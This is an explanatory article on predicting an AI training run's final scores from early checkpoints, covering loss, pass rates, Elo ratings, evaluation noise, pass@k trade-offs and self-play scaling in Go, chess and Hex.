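# Predicting a training run's final capabilities from its early checkpoints

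## What an early forecast of a training run tries to say

A training run is the process that produces an AI model. It starts with a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, and a computer changes those numbers a little at a time so that the network does better at some task. Each round of changes is called a training step, and a big run has thousands or hundreds of thousands of them. During the run, engineers save copies of the network, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint is a working model, so researchers can test it just as they would the finished one. An early forecast predicts the last checkpoint's score from the scores of the first ones, while most of the run is still to come.

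A language model is usually trained in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), which normally comes later, the model attempts tasks, and training reinforces whatever earned reward. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one RL run. At every step, the model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. The algorithm compared each answer's reward with the average for its question, then made answers above the average more likely and those below it less likely. The run lasted 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers.

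The reward in that run came from an automatic check. For mathematics problems, a program compared the model's final answer with the known one; for programming problems, it ran the model's code against tests. *Tulu 3* (2024) gave this method its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and its simplest form, in which a verifiably correct answer earns a fixed reward and any other answer earns zero. The check gives a clean but narrow measurement. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview of the field, notes that the method applies only where a program can judge the output objectively, and that even there the reward usually captures just one aspect of quality.

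The result of a game is a natural check on how well a model plays. In self-play, a model learns from games against copies of itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, started their program AlphaZero from random moves and gave it only the rules. It played both sides of every game, scored the result as a win, draw or loss, and adjusted its network to predict results better and to favour the moves its search had selected. The updated network then played the next games. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, after 300,000 of its 700,000 training steps.

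### Three curves and a stretched axis

Plotted in order, checkpoint scores make a curve. Three kinds of score account for nearly all the curves in this field.

Loss measures how well a model predicts text. It is the average, over all the tokens in a text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a quarter would have a loss of 1.39. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post about progress in pretraining, calls this quantity log-perplexity and reports values on the company's own code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a much later model. If those are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% to 40% to 47%. Although these steps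 look small, the model at 0.76 was the one that began to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics.

Pass rate, often written pass@1, is the average share of single attempts that succeed. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) measured it on a held-out validation set, which contains problems similar to the training problems but not used in training. They used 1,000 mathematics problems with 16 attempts at each, and repeated the measurement every 100 training steps. If 9,600 of the 16,000 attempts succeed, the pass rate is 60%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's pass rate on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over its training run. A pass rate cannot exceed 100%, so any steady rise must eventually slow.

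The Elo rating, which comes from chess, measures playing strength. If one player's rating exceeds another's by d points, the formula for the stronger player's expected score is

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts 1 and a draw counts one half. Equal players expect 0.50. A gap of 100 points gives 0.64, a gap of 200 gives 0.76, and a gap of 400 gives 0.91, or ten points scored for every one conceded. Only gaps carry meaning: adding 1,000 to every rating in the pool changes no prediction. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, dealt with this by giving perfect play a rating of zero, which he could do because a program exists that plays his game perfectly on small boards. The scale also assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. In a game like rock-paper-scissors that assumption fails and the ratings are worthless.

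The horizontal axis of these curves takes more care to read than the vertical one. It usually shows training compute, the computation used so far, which researchers measure in arithmetic operations or in GPU-hours (one processor working for one hour). The scale is usually logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiplications. For example, the stretch from 1,000 to 10,000 GPU-hours is as wide as the one from 10,000 to 100,000.

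Jones's results show why people draw it this way. He trained AlphaZero-style players at Hex, a board game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of the board. Between the random play of the weakest models and the perfect play of the strongest, the best achievable rating rose by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute. This is a log-linear trend, which appears as a straight line when compute is plotted on a logarithmic axis. Doubling the compute therefore adds about 150 points, which gives an expected score of 0.70 under the Elo formula. That is close to Jones's rule of thumb that a player with twice the compute wins two games in three. Each equal gain in rating takes more compute than the last. If going from 100 to 1,000 GPU-hours adds 500 points, the next 500 points take another 9,000 GPU-hours.

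The logarithmic axis also changes what "early" means. After 20% of a run's compute, a forecaster still has to predict across a fivefold increase, about 0.7 of a tenfold step. After half, only a doubling is left, or 0.3 of a step. In their largest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the scores up to 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000. Their fits normally begin at around 1,500 hours, so on the logarithmic axis the part they predicted was about a fifth as wide as the part they fitted. This was a real forecast, and the run followed it closely, but it extended less far than "half the run" suggests.

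### Three forecasts that are easy to confuse

A same-run forecast, like the one just described, uses the beginning of a training run to predict a later point in the same run. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) tests this on 682 real training runs, showing forecasters the first 20% of each and asking them to predict the rest. The main advantage of this kind of forecast is that the model, data and training method mostly stay the same between the evidence and the prediction. But the prediction depends on the run continuing as it began. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run, the developers doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, and performance jumped. Someone extrapolating from the curve at step 8,000 could not have anticipated the jump without knowing that the change was planned.

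It can also be unclear what counts as a single run. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) shows a long, roughly log-linear climb in mathematics and coding scores across several stretches of training. When a run collapsed, or when a better pretrained model became available, the team trained a fresh copy of the model on reasoning from the old run and resumed RL from there. To produce the released model, they merged three specialists and put the result through a final, lighter round of RL. Even a perfect forecast of one specialist's last checkpoint would therefore have covered only one of the three models that were merged.

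A different kind of forecast predicts a large run from smaller ones that have already finished. Jones varied the size of the problem as well as the size of the model. He trained about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and found that a formula fitted to the small boards accurately predicted the best achievable ratings on larger ones. As *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes, a team can use such a rule to work out, before starting the large run, how much compute a desired level of play will take. Microsoft AI used a "scaling ladder" in pretraining for a related purpose. Because the benefit of a change often shrinks as compute grows, the team trained the same design at a series of sizes and adopted a change only if its benefit held up.

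The weak point in forecasting a large run from small ones is that the results may not carry over. Khatri and colleagues found that RL methods that look better on a small compute budget can end up worse on a large one. They also combined the two kinds of forecast. To choose their training recipe, they used runs of up to 16,000 GPU-hours and extrapolated each from its own early scores, before committing 100,000 GPU-hours to a single run. Research on early checkpoints often borrows from small-to-large comparisons in this way, although its aim is to predict a single run's future from that run's own early results.

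Most forecasts that reach the newspapers instead predict the next model from past models, plotted by release date. The research group Epoch AI combines benchmark results into a capability index, on which GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6 in March 2026. A line through such points predicts the score of a future release. But every point is a different model, with its own size, data and training method, so the line describes how fast the industry is improving, and its slope can change when methods change. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that progress sped up around the time reasoning models arrived, along with heavier use of RL and more computation spent on each answer. However, one of its measures, built from coding tasks that allow only five submissions and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

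A bend in that industry-wide line is no reason to expect a bend in any particular run's curve. Each model behind the line could have followed a smooth curve in training, and the acceleration could have come entirely from developers starting to train in a new way. Similarly, a run that falls short of its early forecast may still land on the industry trend.

### What a forecast must contain

A testable forecast specifies which score it predicts, on which problems, from how many attempts, and at what amount of training compute. "The model will keep improving" is too vague to test because almost any outcome fits it. Training steps are a poor substitute for compute, since each step can require more compute as a run goes on. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers became steadily longer during training, and longer answers take more compute to generate.

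An early forecast needs a range as well as a single number. Zhao and colleagues ask each forecaster for three values at every tenth of the run's planned length from 30% to 100%: a middle estimate, a low value that the true score should have a 10% chance of falling below, and a high value that it should have a 10% chance of exceeding. The true score should then fall inside the range about 80% of the time. A single run can cast doubt on a range, but it takes many runs to show that the forecaster's ranges are well judged.

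The last ingredient is something to beat. The usual yardstick is the last-value forecast, the prediction that the score will stay exactly where it was last seen. It takes no skill and no knowledge of AI. Zhao and colleagues build their skill score S on it. For one run,

S = 1 − (average error of the forecast) / (average error of the last-value forecast)

and for many runs they average the error ratios geometrically before subtracting from 1. Suppose a model's pass rate stands at 40% when the forecaster has to commit, and a later checkpoint scores 50%. The last-value forecast misses by 10 points. A prediction of 47% misses by 3, so its skill on that checkpoint is 0.7. A prediction of 65% misses by 15 and has a skill of −0.5, which is worse than having said nothing.

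An error of three points may seem small, but if the score moved by only two points after the forecast, predicting no change would have been more accurate. That baseline is even harder to beat on noisy curves. On smooth loss curves, the best forecaster that Zhao and colleagues tested reached a skill of 0.66. On RL rewards, the best reached 0.43, and the best method in their main comparison that only fitted a curve to past scores reached 0.13. A prediction can be very close to the final score simply because the run had nearly stopped improving, so any claim that an RL run was "predictable" needs to include a comparison with predicting no change.

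How accurate a forecast needs to be depends on its use. A researcher with ten runs under way wants to stop the unpromising ones and use the compute elsewhere. Stopping a 100,000-GPU-hour run at the 20% mark frees 80,000 GPU-hours. For this decision, the forecast only has to rank the runs correctly, even if every predicted score is off by the same amount. The main risk is stopping a run that would have done well later in training.

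A developer who must have safeguards ready before a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, as several companies' safety policies require, has a harder problem. Ranking runs does not help, because there is only one run and the question is whether it will cross a line. The top of the forecast range matters more than the middle, since preparing too late is far worse than preparing too early. The quantity that matters may also be one that nobody is tracking. OpenAI's post expects further "transformative capabilities" as loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, but its author does not know what they will be or whether current tests cover them. A developer could therefore forecast the loss to the second decimal place and still not know which safeguards to build. Because of this uncertainty, the post proposes that developers write their safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough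 to use) and have critics attack them by the time such models first go into use.

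## Measuring checkpoints so that their scores can be extrapolated

Extrapolating a curve of checkpoint scores also extrapolates the errors in those scores. Random errors make the curve jagged, but systematic errors are harder to spot because they can bend it smoothly and look like learning. The size of both kinds of error depends mostly on decisions a team makes before the run begins, starting with which problems to test on.

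### Which problems

Held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems usually give the smoothest curves, because they need the skills that training rewards. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of an open model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted curves to the scores up to step 200, then continued both runs to step 350. The curves predicted later mathematics scores well but were much less dependable on coding and planning. Scores on single benchmarks also fluctuated more than the average over benchmarks. Khatri and colleagues used a held-out validation set, so their extrapolation succeeded under favourable conditions.

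However, scores on such a set are little guide to how the model will perform in its other uses. By step 200, the mathematics-only run had raised the score on AIME 2024 from 14.3% to 33.1% and the score on a coding benchmark from 29.4% to 35.3%. Over the same steps, scores fell from 30.9% to 22.7% on a test of tool use and from 66.2% to 59.6% on a test of following instructions, and a forecaster tracking only held-out mathematics problems would have missed both declines.

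Public benchmarks are closer to real use, but developers can tune their methods to them, and the questions can leak into training data. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) found that RL-trained models did markedly worse on AIME 2025 than on the older exam, and compares this drop to overfitting. Cheng and colleagues' mathematics run fits this pattern. The model scored about the same on both exams before RL, but afterwards it scored 33.1% on the older exam and 25.2% on AIME 2025. But each exam has only 30 problems, so a gap of eight points can easily be chance.

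### How much of the wobble is noise

Suppose a model answers each of n problems once, and its true pass rate on problems of that kind is p. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured score and the true one, is

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

At p = 0.5, the standard error is 9.1 percentage points for 30 problems and 1.6 points for 1,000. A 95% range extends about twice as far in each direction, so a score of 50% on 30 problems is compatible with a true rate from 32% to 68%.

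Sampling more answers per problem removes only part of this error. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which arises because a model answers the same question differently each time, from data noise, which arises because the test could have contained other questions. With K answers per problem,

standard error = √((D + P/K)/n)

where D is the variance of the true success rates across problems and P is the average variance of a single answer around its own problem's rate. The two add up to p(1 − p). Under the spread of difficulty that Wang found to fit many benchmarks, D and P are equal, so each is 0.125 when p is 0.5. On a 30-problem test, going from one answer per problem to 16 then reduces the standard error from 9.1 points to 6.7. Even unlimited sampling would leave 6.5.

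Comparing checkpoints is easier if they are all tested on the same problems. An unusually easy set raises every checkpoint's score, so most of its effect cancels when one score is subtracted from another. The difference between two scores A and B has variance Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B), and the covariance is large when the two models succeed on the same questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that two models' scores need to differ by about 11 points to pass the usual significance test if each model answers each problem once and the analysis doesn't pair their results by problem. With pairing and averaging over many answers, 2 to 4 points are enough.

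A fixed problem set can also give false confidence. If the questions happen to suit the model, the whole curve is several points too high but still looks smooth. This doesn't harm a forecast of the score on that test, but it affects a forecast of the model's ability on similar problems.

Measurements agree well with the formula. On a fixed set of 30 problems with 32 answers each, only prediction noise remains, and the formula gives about 1.1 points. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) repeated such evaluations with three random seeds (the numbers that start the sampling) and found standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.2 points on AIME 2024. Scores based on a single answer per problem vary far more. Hochlehnert and colleagues evaluated nine models with 20 seeds each and saw swings of up to 15 points on AIME 2024. They describe spreads of 5 to 15 points as standard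 deviations, but the score on 30 independent right-or-wrong answers cannot have a standard deviation above 9.1 points, so the largest figures are more likely gaps between the best and worst runs. Under either reading, their advice to average at least ten runs is sound.

Averaging does not correct for settings that shift the score itself. In the same study, changing the temperature, which controls how freely a model departs from its most likely next token, moved accuracy by up to 15 points, and running one model on different hardware moved it by up to 8. The limit on answer length can matter even more. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) compared DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small RL-trained model, with the model it started from on the same 1,000 problems. RL appeared to add 19.1 points with a limit of 8,000 tokens, 8.3 with 16,000 and 7.6 with 32,000. The 8,000-token limit cut off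 30.6% of the starting model's answers but only 12.2% of the RL-trained model's. Unfinished answers count as wrong, so much of the apparent gain at that limit came from the model learning to finish within it.

Scores for agents, which take many actions to complete a task, are noisy too. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. A single-run score could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run chosen, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero. According to a summary of their power analysis in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36. Neighbouring checkpoints often differ by less than 1 point.

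Randomness in training also adds some variation to scores. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) repeated RL runs with three seeds and found standard deviations below 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model and about 0.7 to 1.0 for a 7-billion-parameter model. Three near-identical runs in *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) differed by 1.6 to 2.0 points on average across benchmarks, and by 2.7 to 5.3 on individual benchmarks of 50 to 127 tasks, mostly because of evaluation noise.

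Scores also move between neighbouring checkpoints of one run. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) found that small models' scores on a science benchmark varied within a range of 1.7 points over the last 30 pretraining checkpoints. Predictions of a large model's score from smaller models tended to have larger errors on benchmarks with more of this noise. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found that in RL on models of up to about a billion parameters, the last checkpoint was often not the best. One model averaged 17.5% on a mathematics benchmark at its last checkpoint and 20.2% at the checkpoint the paper's method selected. The average score of the last few checkpoints, chosen in advance, is therefore a better target for a forecast than the last checkpoint's score.

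### What goes on the horizontal axis

Training steps are the easiest unit to record, but the compute used per step can change during a run. If a 1,000-step run generates the same number of answers at every step, but the answers average 2,000 tokens in the first half and 8,000 in the second, the first 500 steps produce only a fifth of the run's tokens. A forecaster using only those steps must therefore extrapolate over a fivefold increase in total tokens. A score that rises linearly with steps will also flatten when plotted against tokens, because each point gained in the second half takes four times as many tokens as in the first.

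Real runs show a milder version of this. Between steps 200 and 350 of Cheng and colleagues' training, the number of steps rose by 75% but total GPU-hours nearly doubled, because answers had grown longer. The logarithm of GPU-hours still rose almost linearly with the logarithm of steps, so changing the axis stretched the curves without adding kinks, and the broad conclusions stayed the same. But some fitted values changed. For the run that included coding problems, the same scores gave an estimated ceiling on the coding benchmark of 48.5% with GPU-hours on the axis and 38.0% with steps.

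The other units also have flaws. Counting tokens accounts for longer answers, but a token late in a long answer takes more computation than an early one because the model has more preceding text to process. Counting operations includes that extra computation and allows comparison across machines, but teams often have to estimate the number. GPU-hours measure the processor time a team pays for, including idle time. If engineers speed up the software halfway through a run, the curve plotted against GPU-hours gets steeper even though the model is learning no faster per answer. The safest practice is to plot scores against operations or GPU-hours and also publish the step count and average answer length, so that readers can redraw the curve in other units.

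### One attempt or many

Whereas pass@1 scores single attempts, pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For a benchmark, pass@k is the average of this quantity over the problems. The two measures can move in opposite directions, as in this invented benchmark of two problems:

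| Checkpoint | Success on problem A | Success on problem B | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 4% | 22% | 96% |
| Late | 80% | 0.2% | 40% | 56% |

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses two-problem examples to explain why RL can raise one measure while lowering another. In an example of this kind, training doubles the success rate on problem A, which the model would have solved within 64 attempts anyway, but nearly eliminates success on problem B.

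Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which set off a lasting debate. During one of their runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Across many benchmarks, the original models overtook their RL-trained versions once both had enough attempts. The team concluded that RL had made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach, without teaching it new ones. A model with hundreds of attempts can hit a correct number by luck, so they read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On a set of school mathematics problems, the original model had at least one sound derivation for 24 of the 25 hard problems it solved, so luck was not the main explanation.

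The total can fall even as a model learns to solve some new problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. Some that the model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, while others stopped being solvable, and the losses increasingly offset the gains. Cheng and colleagues found that the direction of the overall change varied by benchmark. Their mathematics run raised pass@1 on AIME 2024 from 15.7% to 33.5% but lowered pass@1024 from 90.0% to 83.3%. On BoxNet, a puzzle task at which the original model rarely succeeded, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. The decline on AIME could easily be chance, because it came from two problems that the original model had rarely solved, one three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once.

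Yang tested published reversals with proper statistics and found that the effect is real in some models, but smaller and less general than the early plots suggested. Of nine public RL-trained models evaluated at ordinary token limits, only one showed both an early gain and a later loss that were significant when tested alone, and that result was no longer significant after correction for testing several models. On 1,060 new competition problems with a limit of 32,000 tokens, two models with 1.5 billion parameters showed the reversal, each losing about 2 points at 128 attempts, while two with 7 billion showed no statistically supported loss. Where the reversal was real, it came from 2% to 3% of the problems, on which the RL-trained model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer.

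*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) gives a mathematical argument that helps to explain the mixed results. Liu treats RL as moving probability among a fixed set of solution strategies. If each strategy is the only one that solves some problem, then any gain in pass@1 must make some problem less likely to be solved. If, in addition, the hardest problem can be solved only by strategies that are worse than average overall, the original model is certain to have the higher pass@k at large k. But if one strategy is at least as good as all the others on every problem, shifting probability towards it makes no problem less likely to be solved. The proof does not settle whether RL can teach new strategies, because it assumes a fixed set.

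A team that wants to forecast both pass@1 and pass@k therefore has to measure both. Pass@k takes more computation to measure and is noisier. With eight answers per problem on AIME 2024, *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) measured a pass@1 of 27.7% with a standard deviation of 2.0 points, and a pass@8 of 56.5% with a standard deviation of 5.5 points. Once each problem has enough answers to cover the chosen k, it is better to use extra computation on more problems. For DeepScaleR, with a budget of about a million answers and a strict significance threshold, Yang calculated that 4,000 problems with 128 answers each from each model would detect the loss 88% of the time, while 1,000 problems with 512 answers each would detect it 49% of the time.

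### Who the checkpoints play

In games, the choice of opponents matters as much as the choice of problems does in mathematics. The easiest opponents to obtain are earlier checkpoints from the same run, but ratings based only on them tend to inflate. A new checkpoint may beat its predecessor by exploiting a habit that no other player shares. Its rating then rises by the full margin of victory, even though it would do no better against anyone else.

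Selection can also inflate ratings. Leela Zero, an open-source Go project, promoted a new network only if it won about 55% of a match of roughly 400 games against the current best. A 55% score corresponds to a lead of 35 Elo points. The standard error of a 400-game match between equal players is 2.5 percentage points, so a network as strong as the champion would pass about once in 44 attempts. If a project calculates the new network's rating by adding the match margin to the champion's rating, that lucky pass adds at least 35 points without any gain in strength. Unlucky networks are not promoted, so their results do not offset the error.

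Elo ratings can also mislead when checkpoints beat each other in a cycle. Suppose checkpoint 2 scores 70% against checkpoint 1, and checkpoint 3 scores 70% against checkpoint 2. Each result corresponds to a gap of 147 Elo points, so chaining them puts checkpoint 3 ahead of checkpoint 1 by 294 points, which predicts a score of 84%. If checkpoint 1 actually scores 70% against checkpoint 3, the ratings rise steadily even though the newest checkpoint loses to the oldest. Rating all three from matches between every pair makes their ratings equal, which predicts a 50% score in every pairing instead of the actual 70% to 30%.

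Go has a real cycle of this sort. KataGo, a leading open-source program, plays far above the level of the best humans. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an opponent trained against a frozen copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. This opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, yet human amateurs beat it easily. It won by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring before KataGo responded to the threat. Human experts learned this method and used it without a computer's help. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences, including repeated training against such attackers and a different network design, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

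Years of self-play had not removed this weakness, so an accurate forecast of KataGo's self-play rating would not have revealed it. Ratings are more informative when they include outside opponents that stay fixed throughout the run. Fixed opponents keep the scale from drifting, and a varied group of them can expose habits that a program shares with its earlier versions. Silver and colleagues measured AlphaZero against Stockfish for this purpose, and Jones could use perfect play. The opponents need to span a wide range of strength because lopsided matches give imprecise ratings. Scores of 99% and 99.9% imply ratings 400 points apart, but 100 games are too few to distinguish them reliably. Ordinary outside opponents can still fail to expose a flaw like KataGo's, and finding one may require an opponent trained specifically to look for it.

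### Checking a published training curve

- Look up the number of problems and the answers per problem, and work out the standard error. If the caption gives neither, treat small bumps as noise.
- See whether the test problems resemble the training problems. If they do, look for a second curve on something different.
- Confirm that the problems, temperature, token limit and software stayed the same for every checkpoint, and ask what share of answers hit the limit.
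- Redraw the curve with compute on the axis if it shows only steps, especially if answers grew longer.
- Check whether the last point is a planned average or the best checkpoint picked afterwards.
- For claims about what a model can do with many tries, look for pass@k on hundreds of problems or more.
- For a game, find out who the opponents were and whether any came from outside the run.

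## Forecasting playing strength in self-play games

The simplest way to forecast the final strength of a self-play run is to plot the ratings of early checkpoints against the logarithm of training time or compute, fit a straight line, and extend it to the end of the run. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind built just before AlphaZero, is a natural test case because its ratings climbed from the level of random play to far above the best humans.

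### A line through AlphaGo Zero's ratings

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes two training runs that started from random play. The first lasted three days and used a network of 20 blocks (a block is a small group of layers). After 36 hours it overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, which the team gives a rating of 3,739. The three-day run finished with a rating of more than 4,000, according to the World Economic Forum's *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go* (2017). The second run lasted 40 days, used 40 blocks and finished with a rating of 5,185.

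If the rating was 3,739 at 36 hours and exactly 4,000 at 72 hours, it rose by 261 points in one doubling of training time. Forty days is 960 hours, or another 3.74 doublings, so extrapolating at the same rate per doubling gives a final rating of 4,975. That is 210 points below the true figure of 5,185, whereas a forecast that the rating would stay at 4,000 is 1,185 points too low.

This success is fragile because "more than 4,000" is only a lower bound. Each extra 100 points at 72 hours raises the forecast by 474, since it raises both the starting point of the extension and its slope. At 4,100, the line ends 264 points too high, and the real figure was probably higher still. The three-day program beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0, a result with less than a 5% chance unless the true win rate is above 97%, which corresponds to a rating gap of about 600 points. If the same gap held at the faster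 speed of play used for the training curve, the program's rating was near 4,340 after three days. The line then ends near 6,600, which is about 1,400 points too high and worse than predicting no change.

The second run was also separate from the first. Its larger network took about three times as long per training step, so the run lasted 13 times as long but completed only 4.4 times as many steps. Assuming a rating of 4,000 at three days, plotting ratings against steps instead of time lowers the forecast from 4,975 to 4,560. The final tournament also gave the program 5 seconds per move, compared with 0.4 seconds for the training curve. Two ratings from one run and a third from another cannot show whether a straight-line forecast is accurate.

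AlphaZero gives a cleaner view of the late part of training, because a single network trained for 700,000 steps in each game. It overtook Stockfish at chess after 300,000 steps and Elmo, a champion program at shogi (Japanese chess), after 110,000. Matches against the same opponents at the end of training give a rough idea of how much it improved after that. Silver, Hubert and colleagues report in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* that the finished program won 155 and lost 6 of 1,000 games against Stockfish, a score of 57% and a lead of about 50 Elo points. Against Elmo it won 91.2% of its games, a lead of about 400 points.

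The chess run had taken 2.3 times as many steps as when it overtook its rival, and the shogi run 6.4 times as many. The late gains were therefore about 140 Elo points per tenfold increase in steps for chess and 500 for shogi. These estimates are rough because the program had one second per move when it first overtook its rivals but hours per game in the final matches, and because frequent draws compress the Elo scale in chess. Even so, the same algorithm and network design improved at very different rates in the two games, so the rate measured in one game is a poor guide to the rate in another.

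Changes to the learning rate make it harder to predict a run's final strength from its early checkpoints. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the network's weights. In the first version of AlphaZero, Silver and colleagues cut it tenfold three times, from 0.2 to 0.0002. Large steps keep disturbing what the network has learned, so a cut often brings a quick gain followed by slower progress. A forecaster who fits a line to checkpoints from before the first cut has no evidence of how any of the cuts will affect playing strength.

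Two versions of the Go run show how much such details can matter. In the first, AlphaZero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 165,000 steps and 8 hours. In the version that Silver, Hubert and colleagues published a year later, it did so after 74,000 steps and 30 hours. Both runs lasted 700,000 steps, but the first took 34 hours and the later one took 13 days. The later version used a learning-rate schedule that varied by game, which may explain part of the difference in steps. A forecast of the later run's milestone based on the first run would have been too high in steps and too low in hours.

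### Hex, where perfect play is known

Jones's experiments with Hex avoid several of these problems. He trained many networks under nearly the same conditions and could compare them with perfect play. The smallest network had one layer with a single neuron, and the largest had eight layers of 1,024. Jones saved up to 21 checkpoints from each run, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale of compute, for a total of 2,800. He then had each checkpoint play 1,024 games against each opponent on its board size.

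For every amount of compute, he then took the best rating that any run had reached. These best ratings form the compute frontier. On each board the frontier starts flat at the level of random play, rises in a straight line, and flattens again at perfect play. Jones fitted the rising part with

rating = 510 × log₁₀(compute) − 430 × (board size) − 4,400

where compute is the number of arithmetic operations in training, board size is the number of cells along one side, and perfect play has a rating of zero. On a 9×9 board, 10¹⁵ operations give a rating of −620, and 10¹⁶ give −110. A forecaster who extended that line to 10¹⁷ would predict a rating of +400, which means scoring 91% against a perfect player. The true limit is 50%, and the frontier reaches it at about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations. In Hex the forecaster can see this limit coming. Nobody knows where perfect play lies on the rating scale for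 full-size Go or chess, so a forecaster there cannot use it to decide where the line should stop.

Under the same formula, adding one to the board size lowers the rating by 430 points at fixed compute, and compute has to rise about sevenfold to make up the difference. When Jones used small boards to predict results on large ones, the error shrank exponentially with each board he added to the fit. His rule of thumb that the gap between random and perfect play grows by 500 points with each board size needs correcting, because his fitted values give 270, which agrees better with the gap of roughly 2,000 points he reports on the 9×9 board.

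The slope also depends somewhat on how the ratings are calculated. To check that cycles among the players had not created the pattern, Jones rated every checkpoint again using only games against one top player. The frontiers kept their shape but became noisier, and the slope rose from 510 to 600 points per tenfold increase in compute. Forecasts made with the two slopes would differ by 180 points after a hundredfold extrapolation.

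Jones wondered whether ratings would jump at some amount of compute, as they might if a network suddenly learned a key idea. He found no such jumps in the frontier, but he cautions that this could be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules.

His last result concerns compute spent while playing. Before each move, an AlphaZero-style program searches through possible continuations, and a larger search makes it stronger. On the 9×9 board, a program trained with ten times as much compute could keep the same rating with about 15 times less search, until the search shrank to a single position. For example, it could examine about four positions per move instead of 64. More search can likewise make up for less training, so a forecast of playing strength has to specify how much the program will search. Without any search, AlphaGo Zero's final network had a rating of 3,055, which is 2,130 points below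 its rating with search.

### From a slope to a win rate

A slope in Elo points is easier to understand as a win rate. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, start from a model in which each player has a positive strength, and a player's expected score is its own strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. The Elo rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of that strength. If the rating rises by c points with every tenfold increase in compute, strength is therefore proportional to compute raised to the power α = c/400. When player i has had compute Cᵢ and player j has had Cⱼ,

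expected score of i = 1/(1 + (Cⱼ/Cᵢ)^α)

Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero-style programs at Connect Four and at Pentago, in which players try to line up five pieces and rotate a quarter of the board after every move. They repeated each training run with six random seeds and compared the resulting programs with perfect or nearly perfect opponents. In both games α for compute was 0.55, or 220 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute. They calculated that Jones's Hex results correspond to an α of about 1.3. They also tried Oware, a seed-capturing board game, and found a lower value.

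| Game | α for compute | Elo points per tenfold compute | Expected score with twice the compute | Expected score with ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 1.3 | about 500 | 70% | 95% |
| Connect Four | 0.55 | 220 | 59% | 78% |
| Pentago | 0.55 | 220 | 59% | 78% |
| Oware | 0.37 | 148 | 56% | 70% |

The researchers do not know why the slope is so much steeper for Hex. The reason may be the game itself, or that Jones varied both the depth and the width of his networks while the researchers varied only the width. They also left most training settings untuned, and they consider the existence of a power law more important than the specific exponents. A forecaster can reasonably assume a power law for a new game but has to measure the slope again.

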